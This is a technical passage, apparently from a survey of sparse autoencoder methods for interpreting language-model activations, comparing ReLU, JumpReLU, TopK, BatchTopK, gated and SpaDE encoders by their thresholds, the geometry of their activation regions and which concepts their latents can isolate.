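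They explain that the estimate is too high for rare latents. Suppose the true cutoff is 2 and a latent fires once in each of two batches, with values of 5 and 7. Each value is the latent's minimum for that batch because it is the only one, so the latent's threshold is their average, 6. A latent that fires once per batch therefore gets a threshold equal to its average magnitude, which would remove roughly half of its firings. Zhuo and colleagues describe their method as the original BatchTopK procedure, but Bussmann and colleagues used a single global threshold. That avoids the problem because every latent contributes to the same minimum.

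### Why scale matters when latents share a threshold

A common threshold only makes sense if all the latents measure in the same units. Multiply a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number c, and divide its decoder direction by c. Its pre-activation becomes c z_i, and its contribution to the reconstruction when it is on is

(c z_i)(d_i/c) = z_i d_i

as before. But the condition for firing has changed from z_i > θ to c z_i > θ, or z_i > θ/c. If the latent had its own threshold, we could multiply that by c too, and nothing would change. We can't do this with a common θ without affecting every other latent.

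The table shows a latent with a reading of 2 when the threshold is 2.5.

| | Reading | Length of decoder direction | Contribution if on | Common threshold of 2.5 | Own threshold, rescaled with the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 2 | off | off (2 < 2.5) |
| Row doubled, direction halved | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | on | off (4 < 5) |

The ranking in TopK and BatchTopK also depends on each latent's scale, since doubling a latent's reading can move it ahead of others. One remedy is to keep every decoder direction at length 1. Gao and colleagues did this and found that it also slightly improves reconstruction.

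The other remedy is to rank latents by z_i‖d_i‖, the length of what each one would add to the reconstruction. Rescaling leaves this score unchanged. He et al. use it during training, then divide each decoder direction by its length and multiply the matching encoder row and bias by that length, so that z_i itself equals the score. Zhuo et al. call this kind of scoring common practice, and Minder et al. use a version that adds the lengths of a crosscoder's two decoder directions.

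Once activations are in the same units, a common threshold requires every latent to contribute at least θ to the reconstruction before it can fire. This is right in the simplest case, where latents measure their features perfectly, because the best JumpReLU threshold was √λ for all of them. It is less suitable when some latents have more interference than others, because the noisier latents need higher thresholds. Lowering a noisy latent's bias instead of raising its threshold would bring back the ReLU encoder's shrinkage.

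*Sparse but Wrong* points out that no gradient can adjust a BatchTopK threshold directly. K and the distribution of the readings determine it. The encoder keeps K·B of the M·B readings in a batch, so with K = 64 and M = 16,384 the threshold is where the top 0.4% of readings begins. Raising K lowers the threshold unless the readings change.

In that paper's experiments, BatchTopK thresholds were much higher than JumpReLU thresholds and fell as L0 increased. JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0, possibly because the encoder biases also rose, and became more varied. The authors suggest that JumpReLU SAEs cope better with a high L0 because each latent can move its threshold close to the right value. Choosing the wrong K can also distort the features, as a later section discusses.

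### Replacing TopK after training

Researchers also convert ordinary TopK SAEs to use a fixed threshold, because a TopK encoder can't determine whether one latent is on without computing all M pre-activations. When Gao and colleagues split their SAE with 16 million latents into 512 parts, they needed an extra round of communication between processors to find the K largest pre-activations. With a fixed threshold, checking a latent requires only its own encoder row.

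In OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a TopK SAE with about half a million latents and K = 64 on GPT-4o's activations. They then replaced TopK with JumpReLU, using one threshold for all latents, set so that an average of 64 fired per token. This let them compute each latent without computing the others. Their classifiers for content such as harassment and violence worked best with about 1,000 selected latents, so a monitor built this way needs only about 0.2% of the encoder's rows.

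He et al. convert their SAEs in the same way, and add that a feature no longer stays off just because others are stronger. But the conversion changes the code. In the two-input example, TopK keeps 5 from the first input and 1 from the second. A single threshold that keeps an average of one latent per input must lie between 1 and 4, so it keeps 5 and 4 from the first input and nothing from the second. BatchTopK would produce the same code, but this SAE was trained only with one latent on per input.

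Gao and colleagues tested how well TopK SAEs tolerate such changes by varying the number of active latents after training, using either a different K or a fixed threshold. Below the training value of K, the two methods reconstructed equally well at the same L0. Above it, the threshold did worse, and even with TopK, activating more latents reduced the error slightly at first and then increased it sharply. A threshold set to activate K latents on average is therefore at the upper limit of the range where it matches TopK, and it will activate many more than K on some inputs.

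The Multi-TopK loss removes most of this difference by adding the reconstruction error at a second, larger number of active latents, for example the error with K latents plus one eighth of the error with 4K. SAEs trained this way reconstructed almost equally well with a fixed count or a fixed threshold, but did slightly worse with K latents than SAEs trained only for K.

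## How each activation function divides activation space

Every encoder described so far selects a set of latents for an input, then computes each selected latent's magnitude with a linear formula. The boundaries where the selection changes divide activation space into regions. These regions show what a separate threshold adds to a ReLU encoder and how TopK differs from encoders whose latents fire independently.

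### One affine map per region

Let S be the set of latents that are on for some input. As long as S stays the same, each latent in S outputs its pre-activation and every other latent outputs zero. The reconstruction is therefore

x̂ = b_dec + the sum over i in S of (w_i·x + b_i) d_i

This is an affine function of x, meaning a matrix times x plus a constant vector. The constant is b_dec plus the sum of b_i d_i over the latents in S. The formula is the same for ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK encoders, and for gated ones if w_i and b_i come from the magnitude calculation. The encoders differ only in which S they assign to each input.

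*Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and Aazhang, 2020) describes ordinary autoencoders as collections of affine maps, one per region. *SplInterp* applies the same description to SAEs and is by Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), who note that each region's map has a rank no greater than the number of active latents. With 64 active latents, the map flattens the whole region onto a surface of at most 64 dimensions, even if activation space has thousands. Moving x at right angles to all 64 active encoder rows doesn't change the reconstruction unless x enters another region.

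Hindupur and colleagues point out that a latent's receptive field is the union of all the regions where the latent is on. A receptive field can therefore have a simple shape even if it contains an enormous number of regions, or a complicated shape even if each region is simple.

### How many regions a ReLU encoder can have

A ReLU encoder has one hyperplane per latent, and each hyperplane divides activation space in two. The region for a given set S of active latents contains the points on the positive side of every hyperplane belonging to a latent in S and on the negative side of all the others. This region is convex, which means the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

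M latents have 2^M conceivable on/off codes, but they usually divide activation space into fewer regions than that. For example, three latents have 8 codes, but three lines divide a plane into at most 7 regions. Adding the lines one at a time shows why. The first line makes 2 regions. The second crosses the first at one point, which cuts the second line into 2 pieces. Each piece splits an existing region in two, for a total of 4. The third line crosses the other two at two points, which cut it into 3 pieces, so the total rises to 7.

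The same argument works in n dimensions, where the existing hyperplanes cut each new one into regions with one dimension fewer. It gives a maximum of

C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, n)

regions, where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from M. For three lines this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, an example that Su, Gong and colleagues (2026) also use in *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth*. The hyperplanes reach the maximum if they are in general position, which in a plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, derived the same limit for a ReLU layer from tropical geometry, which is based on an algebra where taking the maximum replaces addition.

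Budd and colleagues put the number of ReLU and JumpReLU regions at 2^M, which is the number of possible on/off codes for M latents. The maximum number of regions equals 2^M only if M is no larger than n, the dimension of activation space, and SAEs normally have far more latents than dimensions. For 16,384 latents on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 2B, there are about 10^4,932 codes but at most about 10^2,888 regions.

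Either number is far larger than any training set. If an SAE is trained on 8 billion activation vectors, those vectors fall in at most 8 billion regions, so nearly all of its regions contain no training data. The SAE can still give sensible reconstructions there, because its map on a new region is built from latents it learned in other regions. The number of regions is therefore a poor guide to an SAE's quality.

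### Parallel hyperplanes for firing and measuring

A JumpReLU latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a ReLU latent with its bias lowered by θ_i. A ReLU encoder can therefore produce every partition that a JumpReLU encoder can, and each latent's receptive field is still a half-space, the region on one side of a hyperplane. Training may still lead the two encoders to different partitions.

A JumpReLU latent's firing boundary is the hyperplane z_i = θ_i, but its magnitude is measured from the parallel hyperplane z_i = 0, which is θ_i/‖w_i‖ away. Only the firing boundary separates regions, because a latent with a positive threshold is off immediately on both sides of z_i = 0.

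We can now state the difference between the two encoders exactly. Take a JumpReLU SAE and replace each latent with the ReLU latent that fires on the same inputs, keeping the encoder rows and the decoder. On every region, the matrix stays the same, but the reconstruction loses

the sum over i in S of θ_i d_i

This missing vector is the shrinkage that comes from using the same boundary to detect a feature and to measure its size. It differs between regions. With two latents and thresholds of 0.5, it is 0 when both are off, 0.5d_1 or 0.5d_2 when only one is on, and 0.5(d_1 + d_2) when both are on. Changing the decoder bias adds the same vector in every region, so it can't correct the shrinkage in all of them.

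A tied gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, so it has the same geometry. A BatchTopK encoder also has this geometry at inference, when all latents share one threshold θ. The gap between latent i's two hyperplanes is then θ/‖w_i‖. With θ = 2, the gap is 2 for a latent whose row has length 1 and 0.5 for one whose row has length 4. During training, BatchTopK has no fixed regions in R^n, because an input's code also depends on the rest of the batch.

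A sign-aware gated latent has two parallel firing boundaries, one on each side of its dead zone. Three such latents in a plane have three pairs of parallel boundary lines, which can divide the plane into 19 regions.

### Wedges from untied gates

If a gated latent has separate encoder rows for its gate and its magnitude, its two hyperplanes do not have to be parallel. The latent's output is positive only where the gate and magnitude pre-activations are both positive, so its receptive field is the overlap of two half-spaces, which is a wedge.

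Suppose the gate computes x_1 − 1 and the magnitude is 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the coordinates of x. The latent fires when x_1 > 1 and 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2 > 0. The two rows point 53° apart, so the region where the latent fires is a wedge with an opening of 180° − 53° = 127°. As the angle between the rows shrinks to zero, the wedge widens into a half-space, which is the tied case.

The output rises gradually from zero when the input crosses the side of the wedge set by the magnitude, as in a ReLU latent. On the side set by the gate, the output jumps by an amount that depends on where the input crosses. It jumps to 1.4 at (1, 1) and to 0.6 at (1, 0), but does not jump at the tip of the wedge, (1, −0.75).

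This latent is off for exactly the inputs outside the wedge, and these form a non-convex set. For example, the latent is off at (0, 2) and (4, −4) but on at (2, −1), halfway between them. A set of inputs with the same on/off code can therefore be non-convex or even consist of separate pieces, which can't happen with a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder. The autoencoder still applies a single affine map to the whole set.

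### TopK boundaries lie where two latents tie

In a TopK encoder, no single latent has a firing boundary of its own. The code changes when a latent that is on ties with a latent that is off. Latents i and j tie where z_i = z_j, or

(w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j) = 0

The points where two latents' readings tie also form a hyperplane, perpendicular to the difference between the two encoder rows. Only part of this hyperplane is a boundary. For example, if K = 2, a tie between the two largest readings makes no difference because both latents are on anyway.

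In the region for S, each of the K latents in S must have a larger reading than each of the M − K latents outside it. This gives K(M − K) linear inequalities, or just over a million for K = 64 and M = 16,384, while a JumpReLU region is defined by only M. Many of the inequalities will be redundant. Each inequality limits the region to a half-space, so the region is convex.

In a TopK autoencoder, a latent's receptive field may not be convex. This can happen with three latents whose rows are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), with no biases and K = 2.

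| Input | Readings | Latents that are on |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 4, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 2, 2 | 2 and 3 |
| (1, −2) | 1, 0, 4 | 1 and 3 |

Latent 1 has the same reading on all three inputs, but it is off on the middle one because both competing latents have higher readings there. If we count only positive outputs, its receptive field consists of two separate sectors, one above the middle input and one below. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect rank interference.

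### The regions of TopK form a power diagram

A Voronoi diagram starts from a set of points, called centres, and divides space into cells according to which centre is nearest. A power diagram is a weighted version. Each centre μ_i has a weight α_i, and x belongs to the cell with the smallest value of

‖x − μ_i‖² − α_i

A larger weight gives a centre a larger cell. The boundaries are still flat, because every centre's value includes ‖x‖², which cancels when we compare two centres. In a K-th order power diagram, a cell contains all the points for which the same K centres have the smallest values.

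Budd and colleagues proved that the regions of a TopK encoder always form a K-th order power diagram. The proof needs only one identity. Expanding the square gives ‖x − w_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2w_i·x + ‖w_i‖². Subtract 2b_i + ‖w_i‖² from both sides, and use z_i = w_i·x + b_i:

‖x − w_i‖² − (2b_i + ‖w_i‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2z_i

The left-hand side is the power-diagram value for a centre at w_i with weight 2b_i + ‖w_i‖². On the right, ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so a latent with a larger z_i has a smaller value. The K latents with the largest pre-activations therefore have the K centres with the smallest values, which proves the result.

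Conversely, for any centres μ_i and weights α_i, setting w_i = μ_i and b_i = (α_i − ‖μ_i‖²)/2 gives a TopK encoder with exactly the cells they define. Budd and colleagues suggest that researchers could use this to design encoders with a chosen geometry.

There are C(M, K) ways to choose K latents, or about 10^180 for K = 64 and M = 16,384. Su and colleagues find the same binomial count in mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks k of N subnetworks by the same rule. But the cells for some of these choices can be empty. Suppose the input is a single number and there are four latents, numbered from the lowest slope to the highest, with K = 2. As the input increases, every change in the selected pair replaces a latent with one that has a higher slope. Such replacements can't turn {1, 4} into {2, 3} or the reverse, so the two pairs can't both occur, and at least one of the six cells is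 always empty.

This example also shows a limit on TopK's flexibility. Budd and colleagues prove that a K-th order power diagram is itself an ordinary power diagram with one cell for each set of K latents, centred on the average of their encoder rows. The reverse is false: six centres spaced along a line make six cells, which four latents with K = 2 can't reproduce. The M encoder rows determine all the centres, so training can't move one region without affecting others. (Budd and colleagues try to show this with the corners of a regular hexagon, which they say cannot be the six midpoints of four points. In fact, they are the midpoints for the corners of an equilateral triangle together with its centre. The conclusion is right all the same.)

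### When the regions are cones

In a TopK encoder that subtracts b_dec and has no per-latent biases, moving an input along a ray from b_dec doesn't change which latents are active. Each region is therefore a cone with its tip at b_dec, as Hindupur and colleagues note. If the encoder doesn't subtract b_dec, the tip is at the origin.

Separate biases for each latent usually destroy this shape. For example, with K = 1 and four latents whose rows are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the regions without biases are four 90° sectors. If the first two latents each have a bias of 1, the input (0.5, 1.2) produces readings of 1.5, 0.5, 1.2 and −1.2, so latent 1 fires. An input four times as large, (2, 4.8), lies on the same ray but produces 3, −1, 4.8 and −4.8, so latent 3 fires and the input falls in a different region.

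Some biases leave the regions as cones. Adding the same number to every bias doesn't change the ranking, and biases of the form b_i = −w_i·p only move the tip of every cone to p. With three latents in a plane whose tie lines aren't parallel, every choice of biases combines these two changes, so the regions are still cones in the smallest examples.

The regions of a bias-free ReLU encoder are cones too, but positive JumpReLU thresholds break them.

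### Three latents in a plane

The three unit directions from the first worked example, 120° apart, show how the partitions differ. The encoder rows again equal the decoder directions:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−0.5, 0.866), w_3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

With ReLU and zero biases, the boundaries are three lines through the origin, which make six regions of 60° each. Exactly one latent is on in three of the regions, and exactly two are on in the other three. The three readings always add up to zero, so they can't all be positive or all negative.

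With JumpReLU and thresholds of 0.5, each line moves 0.5 away from the origin in the direction of its encoder row. The lines now form a triangle around the origin and divide the plane into 7 regions. Every latent is off inside the triangle. Outside it, each side borders a region with one latent on, and each corner touches a region with two on.

Top-1 has 3 regions, each a 120° sector centred on one of the rows. With no biases and rows of length 1, all the weights in the power diagram are equal, so the regions form an ordinary Voronoi diagram of the three row tips.

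The input (1.2, 0.9) has readings of 1.2, 0.18 and −1.38, and the input (0.3, 0) has readings of 0.3, −0.15 and −0.15. The table shows how four encoders treat them.

| Encoder | Regions | Outputs on (1.2, 0.9) | Reconstruction | Outputs on (0.3, 0) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, biases of 0 | 6 | 1.2, 0.18, 0 | (1.11, 0.16) | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0.3, 0) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | 7 | 1.2, 0, 0 | (1.2, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
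| ReLU, biases of −0.5 | 7 | 0.7, 0, 0 | (0.7, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |
| Top-1 | 3 | 1.2, 0, 0 | (1.2, 0) | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0.3, 0) |

JumpReLU and the ReLU encoder with biases of −0.5 have the same 7 regions and produce the same on/off codes. But on the first input, the ReLU encoder outputs 0.7 instead of JumpReLU's 1.2, which raises the squared error from 0.81 to 1.06.

The ReLU encoder with zero biases has the smallest error on the first input, 0.56, but needs a second latent to achieve it. If the reading of 0.18 is only interference, the extra latent makes the code harder to interpret.

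We can also use the first input to check the power-diagram identity. Its squared distance from w_1 is 0.85, and subtracting the weight of 1 gives −0.15. The other side, ‖x‖² − 2z_1, is 2.25 − 2.4, which is also −0.15.

### Jumps at the boundaries

When an input crosses from one region to another, the autoencoder switches to a different affine map. The reconstruction jumps if the two maps give different outputs at the boundary.

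If the input crosses latent i's firing boundary, the contributions of all the other latents change smoothly. The only possible jump comes from z_i d_i, which appears as the latent turns on. For a ReLU latent z_i is 0 at the boundary, so there is no jump. For a JumpReLU latent z_i equals θ_i, so the reconstruction jumps by

θ_i d_i

In the three-latent example, JumpReLU reconstructs an input just to the left of (0.5, 0) as (0, 0) and one just to the right as about (0.5, 0). If the decoder directions have length 1, the reconstruction from a BatchTopK encoder with a global threshold θ jumps by the same distance, θ, when any latent crosses the threshold.

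In a TopK encoder, one latent replaces another. If latents i and j tie at a reading of t, the reconstruction loses t d_j and gains t d_i, so it jumps by

t(d_i − d_j)

The jump has length t√(2 − 2d_i·d_j) for directions of length 1. It is small if the two directions are similar and reaches 2t if they are opposite. It also varies along the boundary. In the Top-1 example, latents 1 and 2 tie along a ray from the origin. There is no jump at the origin, but at (1, 1.73), where t = 1, the reconstruction switches between (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.866), a distance of 1.73. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 3, so the jump does not change the accuracy.

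JumpReLU needs a jump because a latent outputs the feature's full measured size as soon as it fires. A continuous output that is zero below the threshold must also be zero at the threshold. The jump therefore disappears only if the measured size at the threshold is zero, in which case the function is ReLU. A steep ramp could replace the jump, but the latent would output incorrect magnitudes on the ramp.

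Because of these jumps, a tiny change in an activation vector can noticeably change its reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also worry that, because language models contain no step functions, an encoder with steps might fit activations in ways unrelated to the model's computation. They found no evidence of overfitting on held-out data or in human ratings of the latents, but they note that these checks don't show whether the latents correspond to causally meaningful stages of the model's computation.

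Jumps may also complicate training. Budd and colleagues devised a method that alternates between updating the encoder, which moves the regions, and using ordinary least squares to solve exactly for the best decoder with the codes fixed. With ReLU and activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method worked better than standard training, especially when data were scarce. With TopK it was unstable unless K was large, and it still did worse than standard training at K = 320 and K = 640. Their convergence result requires a smooth approximation to either activation function, and TopK isn't continuous. But the method worked well with TopK on small images of handwritten digits, so the jumps can't fully explain the problems on Gemma.

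### Between k-means and local principal components

K-means clustering divides data into k groups and represents each point by the average of its group. The regions belonging to the groups are the cells of a Voronoi diagram. We can treat k-means as an autoencoder whose code for a point is only the index of the point's group.

An SAE would work in much the same way if it passed only its on/off code to the decoder. The decoder could then do no better than return one fixed vector for each region, the average of the inputs in it. In the three-latent example, Top-1 puts (1.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0) in the same region, so the decoder would need their magnitudes, 1.2 and 0.3, to reconstruct them differently.

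A Top-1 SAE can also approximate k-means arbitrarily closely if its decoder vectors can have any length. Let μ_i be the mean of cluster i and C a very large number, and let latent i have encoder row μ_i, bias C − ‖μ_i‖²/2 and decoder vector μ_i/C. All the weights in the power diagram then equal 2C, so the latent whose cluster mean is nearest to the input fires. Its activation is approximately C, so its contribution to the reconstruction is approximately μ_i.

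Budd and colleagues also consider which affine map of rank at most K would be most accurate on each region if the regions were fixed. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives the answer. The best map projects each input's deviation from the region's average input onto the K directions of greatest variance, then adds the average back. If each direction adds a penalty of λ per input, it is worth including only when the variance along it exceeds λ. This resembles the hard-thresholding rule for a single latent.

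No SAE with the same regions and ranks can have a lower squared error than this local PCA. But local PCA uses different directions in each region, so the first number in one region's code is unrelated to the first number in another's. An SAE uses the same M decoder directions in every region. This loses some accuracy, but it means each latent can keep the same meaning across regions, which researchers need in order to interpret it.

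Budd and colleagues illustrated the comparison with 100 points in a plane: 40 along a noisy horizontal line, 30 in a dense square and 30 along a noisy diagonal. They trained Top-1 and Top-3 SAEs with 80 latents and compared them with k-means with three clusters and local PCA with one direction in each of those clusters. The SAEs had lower errors than k-means but higher errors than local PCA.

They describe this as agreeing with the theory, but the theory compares methods that use the same regions, and these methods used different ones. K-means had 3 regions, while the Top-1 SAE could have up to 80, so its advantage may come from finer regions rather than from its magnitudes. The Top-3 SAE could in principle have reconstructed every point exactly, because two suitable latents that are always on can reproduce a plane. Its higher error than local PCA must therefore come from training.

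## Which concepts each shape of region can isolate

Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that turn it on, so the shape of its receptive field limits what it can represent. A ReLU latent can fire on Korean text alone only if some half-space contains the activation vectors for Korean text and none for other text. Hindupur and colleagues make this argument in general terms. They treat a concept as a set of activation vectors that belong together, and argue that a latent can match a concept only if its receptive field can take the same shape.

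### What each encoder assumes

The receptive field of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space, so the latent can isolate a concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent without its own bias has a receptive field made of cones that meet at b_dec, so it cannot separate two concepts that lie in the same direction from b_dec, even if they are at different distances.

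TopK also turns on K latents for every input. This suits concepts that all have the same intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a concept's examples vary. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders can use more latents for some concepts than for others.

Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that real networks break both assumptions. Some features depend on an activation's size as well as its direction. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth seems to need only one.

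JumpReLU's separate threshold makes no difference here, because it changes a latent's magnitude and not the shapes that its receptive field can take.

### Clusters that no line can separate

To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues placed six round clusters of points in a plane, 60° apart as seen from the origin and alternating between distances 3 and 1 from it. They trained SAEs with 128 latents and scored how well each latent detected each cluster. The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that fall in the cluster) and recall (the share of the cluster on which it fires), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

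ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on an inner one. Geometry explains most of this difference. The outer clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the inner clusters lie inside it. Any half-plane that covers the centre of an inner cluster must also cover a corner of the triangle. At best, a latent fires on all of one inner cluster and all of one outer cluster, which gives a precision of ½, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67, still higher than the trained latents reached.

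TopK latents should be able to isolate all six clusters, because each cluster lies in a different direction, but they scored fairly poorly on both kinds of cluster. Two perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct any point in a plane, and the TopK SAEs, which had K of at least 4, learned to represent all the data with two latents. A receptive field of the right shape is therefore necessary but not sufficient for isolating a concept, because the loss rewards reconstruction rather than having one latent per cluster.

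Hindupur and colleagues did not test gated encoders, but an untied one could in principle succeed where JumpReLU fails. Each of its latents fires on a wedge, and a 60° wedge with its tip at the origin covers one inner cluster and no other. To form that wedge, the gate and magnitude rows would have to point 120° apart, each 60° from the cluster's direction. The latent would then detect the cluster well but measure its size along the wrong direction.

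### Clusters of unequal dimension

The second experiment used five clusters with equal total variance in a 128-dimensional space. Their intrinsic dimensions were 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. The SAEs had 512 latents.

By design, TopK used the same number of latents, K, for every cluster. It explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed K = 8. This is roughly as expected, because a fixed set of K perpendicular directions accounts for only K/d of the variance in a round cluster of dimension d, or 27% when K = 8 and d = 30. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for the larger clusters and explained at least 80% of the variance in nearly all of them. In their denser versions, though, latents belonging to different clusters often fired together.

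BatchTopK removes TopK's strict limit by letting the number of active latents vary. But it allocates latents to large readings, which don't always come from the concepts with the most dimensions. Suppose each cluster has a total variance of 1 and each axis has two latents, one for each sign. In a d-dimensional cluster, readings along an axis then have a standard deviation of 1/√d. The table shows the average number of latents that would exceed a common threshold, ignoring any needed for the clusters' centres.

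| Dimension of cluster | Latents on, threshold 0.05 | Latents on, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| 14 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| 30 | 23.5 | 8.2 |
| 62 | 43.0 | 7.1 |
| 126 | 72.4 | 3.1 |

The number of active latents rises with a cluster's dimension when the threshold is low, but when it is high, the 126-dimensional cluster has fewer active latents than the 6-dimensional one, because its variance is spread over many small readings. Letting the number of active latents vary therefore helps with clusters of unequal dimension only if the code isn't too sparse.

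BatchTopK also lacks TopK's flexible shapes, because its receptive fields at inference are half-spaces. Hindupur and colleagues' argument then implies that a BatchTopK latent, like a JumpReLU latent, can isolate only linearly separable concepts.

### SpaDE, an encoder based on distance

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder) to handle both kinds of concept. Each encoder row w_i is a prototype, a point in activation space, and the latent responds to the input's distance from it:

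f_i = max(0, τ − λ‖x − w_i‖²)

Here λ is a learned scale, not a sparsity penalty. For each input, the encoder sets τ so that the outputs add up to 1. If λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.5 and 3, then τ is 0.85 and the outputs are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the squared distances are instead 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all three latents are active. The number of active latents therefore depends on how many prototypes are about as close as the nearest one. A larger λ makes the code sparser. With λ = 10, only the latent for the nearest prototype is active in the first example.

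Training penalizes each latent's output times the squared distance from the input to that latent's prototype, which pulls prototypes towards the data. A latent's receptive field is a union of convex pieces around its prototype, so it can surround a cluster that no hyperplane separates from the rest of the data.

SpaDE's best latents scored an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer clusters. In the second experiment, SpaDE with one setting used almost exactly as many latents for each cluster as the cluster had dimensions. Its main flaw was that it tended to specialise too much, and it appeared to split one of the six clusters in two.

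SpaDE does not separate detection from measurement. A latent's output rises from zero as the input enters its receptive field, as in a ReLU encoder, and the same distance determines whether the latent fires and how strongly. Hindupur and colleagues say SpaDE avoids shrinkage because its outputs always add up to 1. But this constraint also makes the outputs mixing proportions rather than measurements of how strongly a feature is present, and it requires at least one latent to be on even if the input contains nothing of interest.

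### Parts of speech and image classes

Hindupur and colleagues then tested activations from trained networks, starting with a two-layer transformer that they trained on sentences from a simple artificial grammar. The concepts were parts of speech. TopK needed a different K for each part of speech to bring the error below 5% of that part of speech's variance. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower, and their scores peaked at different sparsities for different parts of speech. The comparison gave the other designs an advantage, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the best results from a sweep of settings for each of them but reused SpaDE's settings from the synthetic data.

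The second network was DINOv2, a vision model, and the concepts were ten classes of photographs. SpaDE's latents again matched single classes best, a few of them perfectly, including those for English springer spaniels and French horns. These SAEs had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 coordinates of the activation vectors, so the test gives little evidence about the very wide SAEs trained on language models.

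These results support the claim that shape matters, but the concepts in each test are mutually exclusive. A point belongs to one cluster, a word has one part of speech and a photograph has one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, which favours an encoder that sorts inputs by the nearest prototype.

### What biases add to TopK

The claim that TopK needs separation by angle applies only to encoders without per-latent biases, such as the one that Hindupur and colleagues analysed.

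With separate biases, TopK can also separate concepts by distance. If each bias is b_i = −‖w_i‖²/2, all the weights in the power diagram are zero, and the encoder selects the K prototypes nearest to the input. For example, suppose two concepts lie on the same ray, at distances 1 and 3, and K = 1. Latents with rows 1 and 3 and biases −0.5 and −4.5 have these readings:

| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent that fires |
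|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2 |

Without the biases, TopK would select latent 2 for both inputs. The biases also change the magnitudes to 0.5 and 4.5, where the inputs are 1 and 3. With decoder directions of length 1, the first reconstruction is too small and the second too large, so no shared decoder bias can correct both. TopK uses the same number to rank a latent and to measure the feature's size, so a bias that improves the selection can make the measurement worse.

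### Several latents for one concept

A concept can match a group of latents instead of a single one. Zhang and colleagues worked out which concepts a group of ReLU latents can isolate, counting the group as on only when all its latents are on. They use the convex hull of a set, which is the smallest convex region that contains the set.

One ReLU latent can isolate a concept if the convex hull of the concept and the convex hull of all the other data don't touch. A group needs much less. It is enough that none of the other data lies in, or comes arbitrarily close to, the convex hull of the concept. The inner clusters in the plane fail the first condition but essentially meet the second, since several half-planes can each cut off a different neighbour. A ring with another concept in the middle fails both, because any intersection of half-spaces that covers the ring also covers its centre. (A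 reader who also checked which latents were off could still pick out the ring.)

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on eight clusters in a plane. In one ReLU SAE, the best single latent for a cluster surrounded by others scored an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven latents scored 0.887. In a TopK SAE of similar sparsity, the best single latent scored 0.441 and a group of three scored 0.958. So the half-space limit applies to single latents, not to the code as a whole.

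A concept can need a group of latents even when its shape would let a single half-space isolate it. The same ReLU SAE had not learned a suitable latent for an outlying cluster, and using three latents raised the cluster's score from 0.475 to 0.996. Other SAEs isolated that cluster with a single half-space.

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts in real data: ten classes of photographs, and ratings from one to five stars for sentences from restaurant and business reviews. With ReLU SAEs, a group of latents scored best for 13 of the concepts. When they compared ReLU and TopK SAEs, a single TopK latent scored best for 12. This is the strongest support for the 2025 claim that competition gives TopK latents more flexible shapes. These TopK encoders had per-latent biases, so the result does not show that separation by angle is enough.

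A poor match can also mean that the researchers were looking for the wrong concept. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B for latents that detect a word's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the matching tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched the letter. The latents for "b" also fired on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so they seem to track something like a "b" near the start of a word. Firing on these tokens lowers a latent's F1 score even if the latent tracks a property that the model uses.

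In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) study groups of latents mainly through their decoder directions. They test whether a few decoder directions can add up to the direction that a supervised image model learned for a human-labelled concept. They also measure how well the latents' activations agree with those of the supervised concepts. The match was best at intermediate levels of sparsity. The cones in the title are the sets of vectors that a few directions can add up to, not receptive fields, so the result gives little evidence about which shapes of region can isolate a concept.

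### Concepts that form curves

Many concepts vary continuously, and their activation vectors lie along a curve or curved surface, often called a manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such shapes in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for years. Moving an activation along the curve changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the model uses these shapes.

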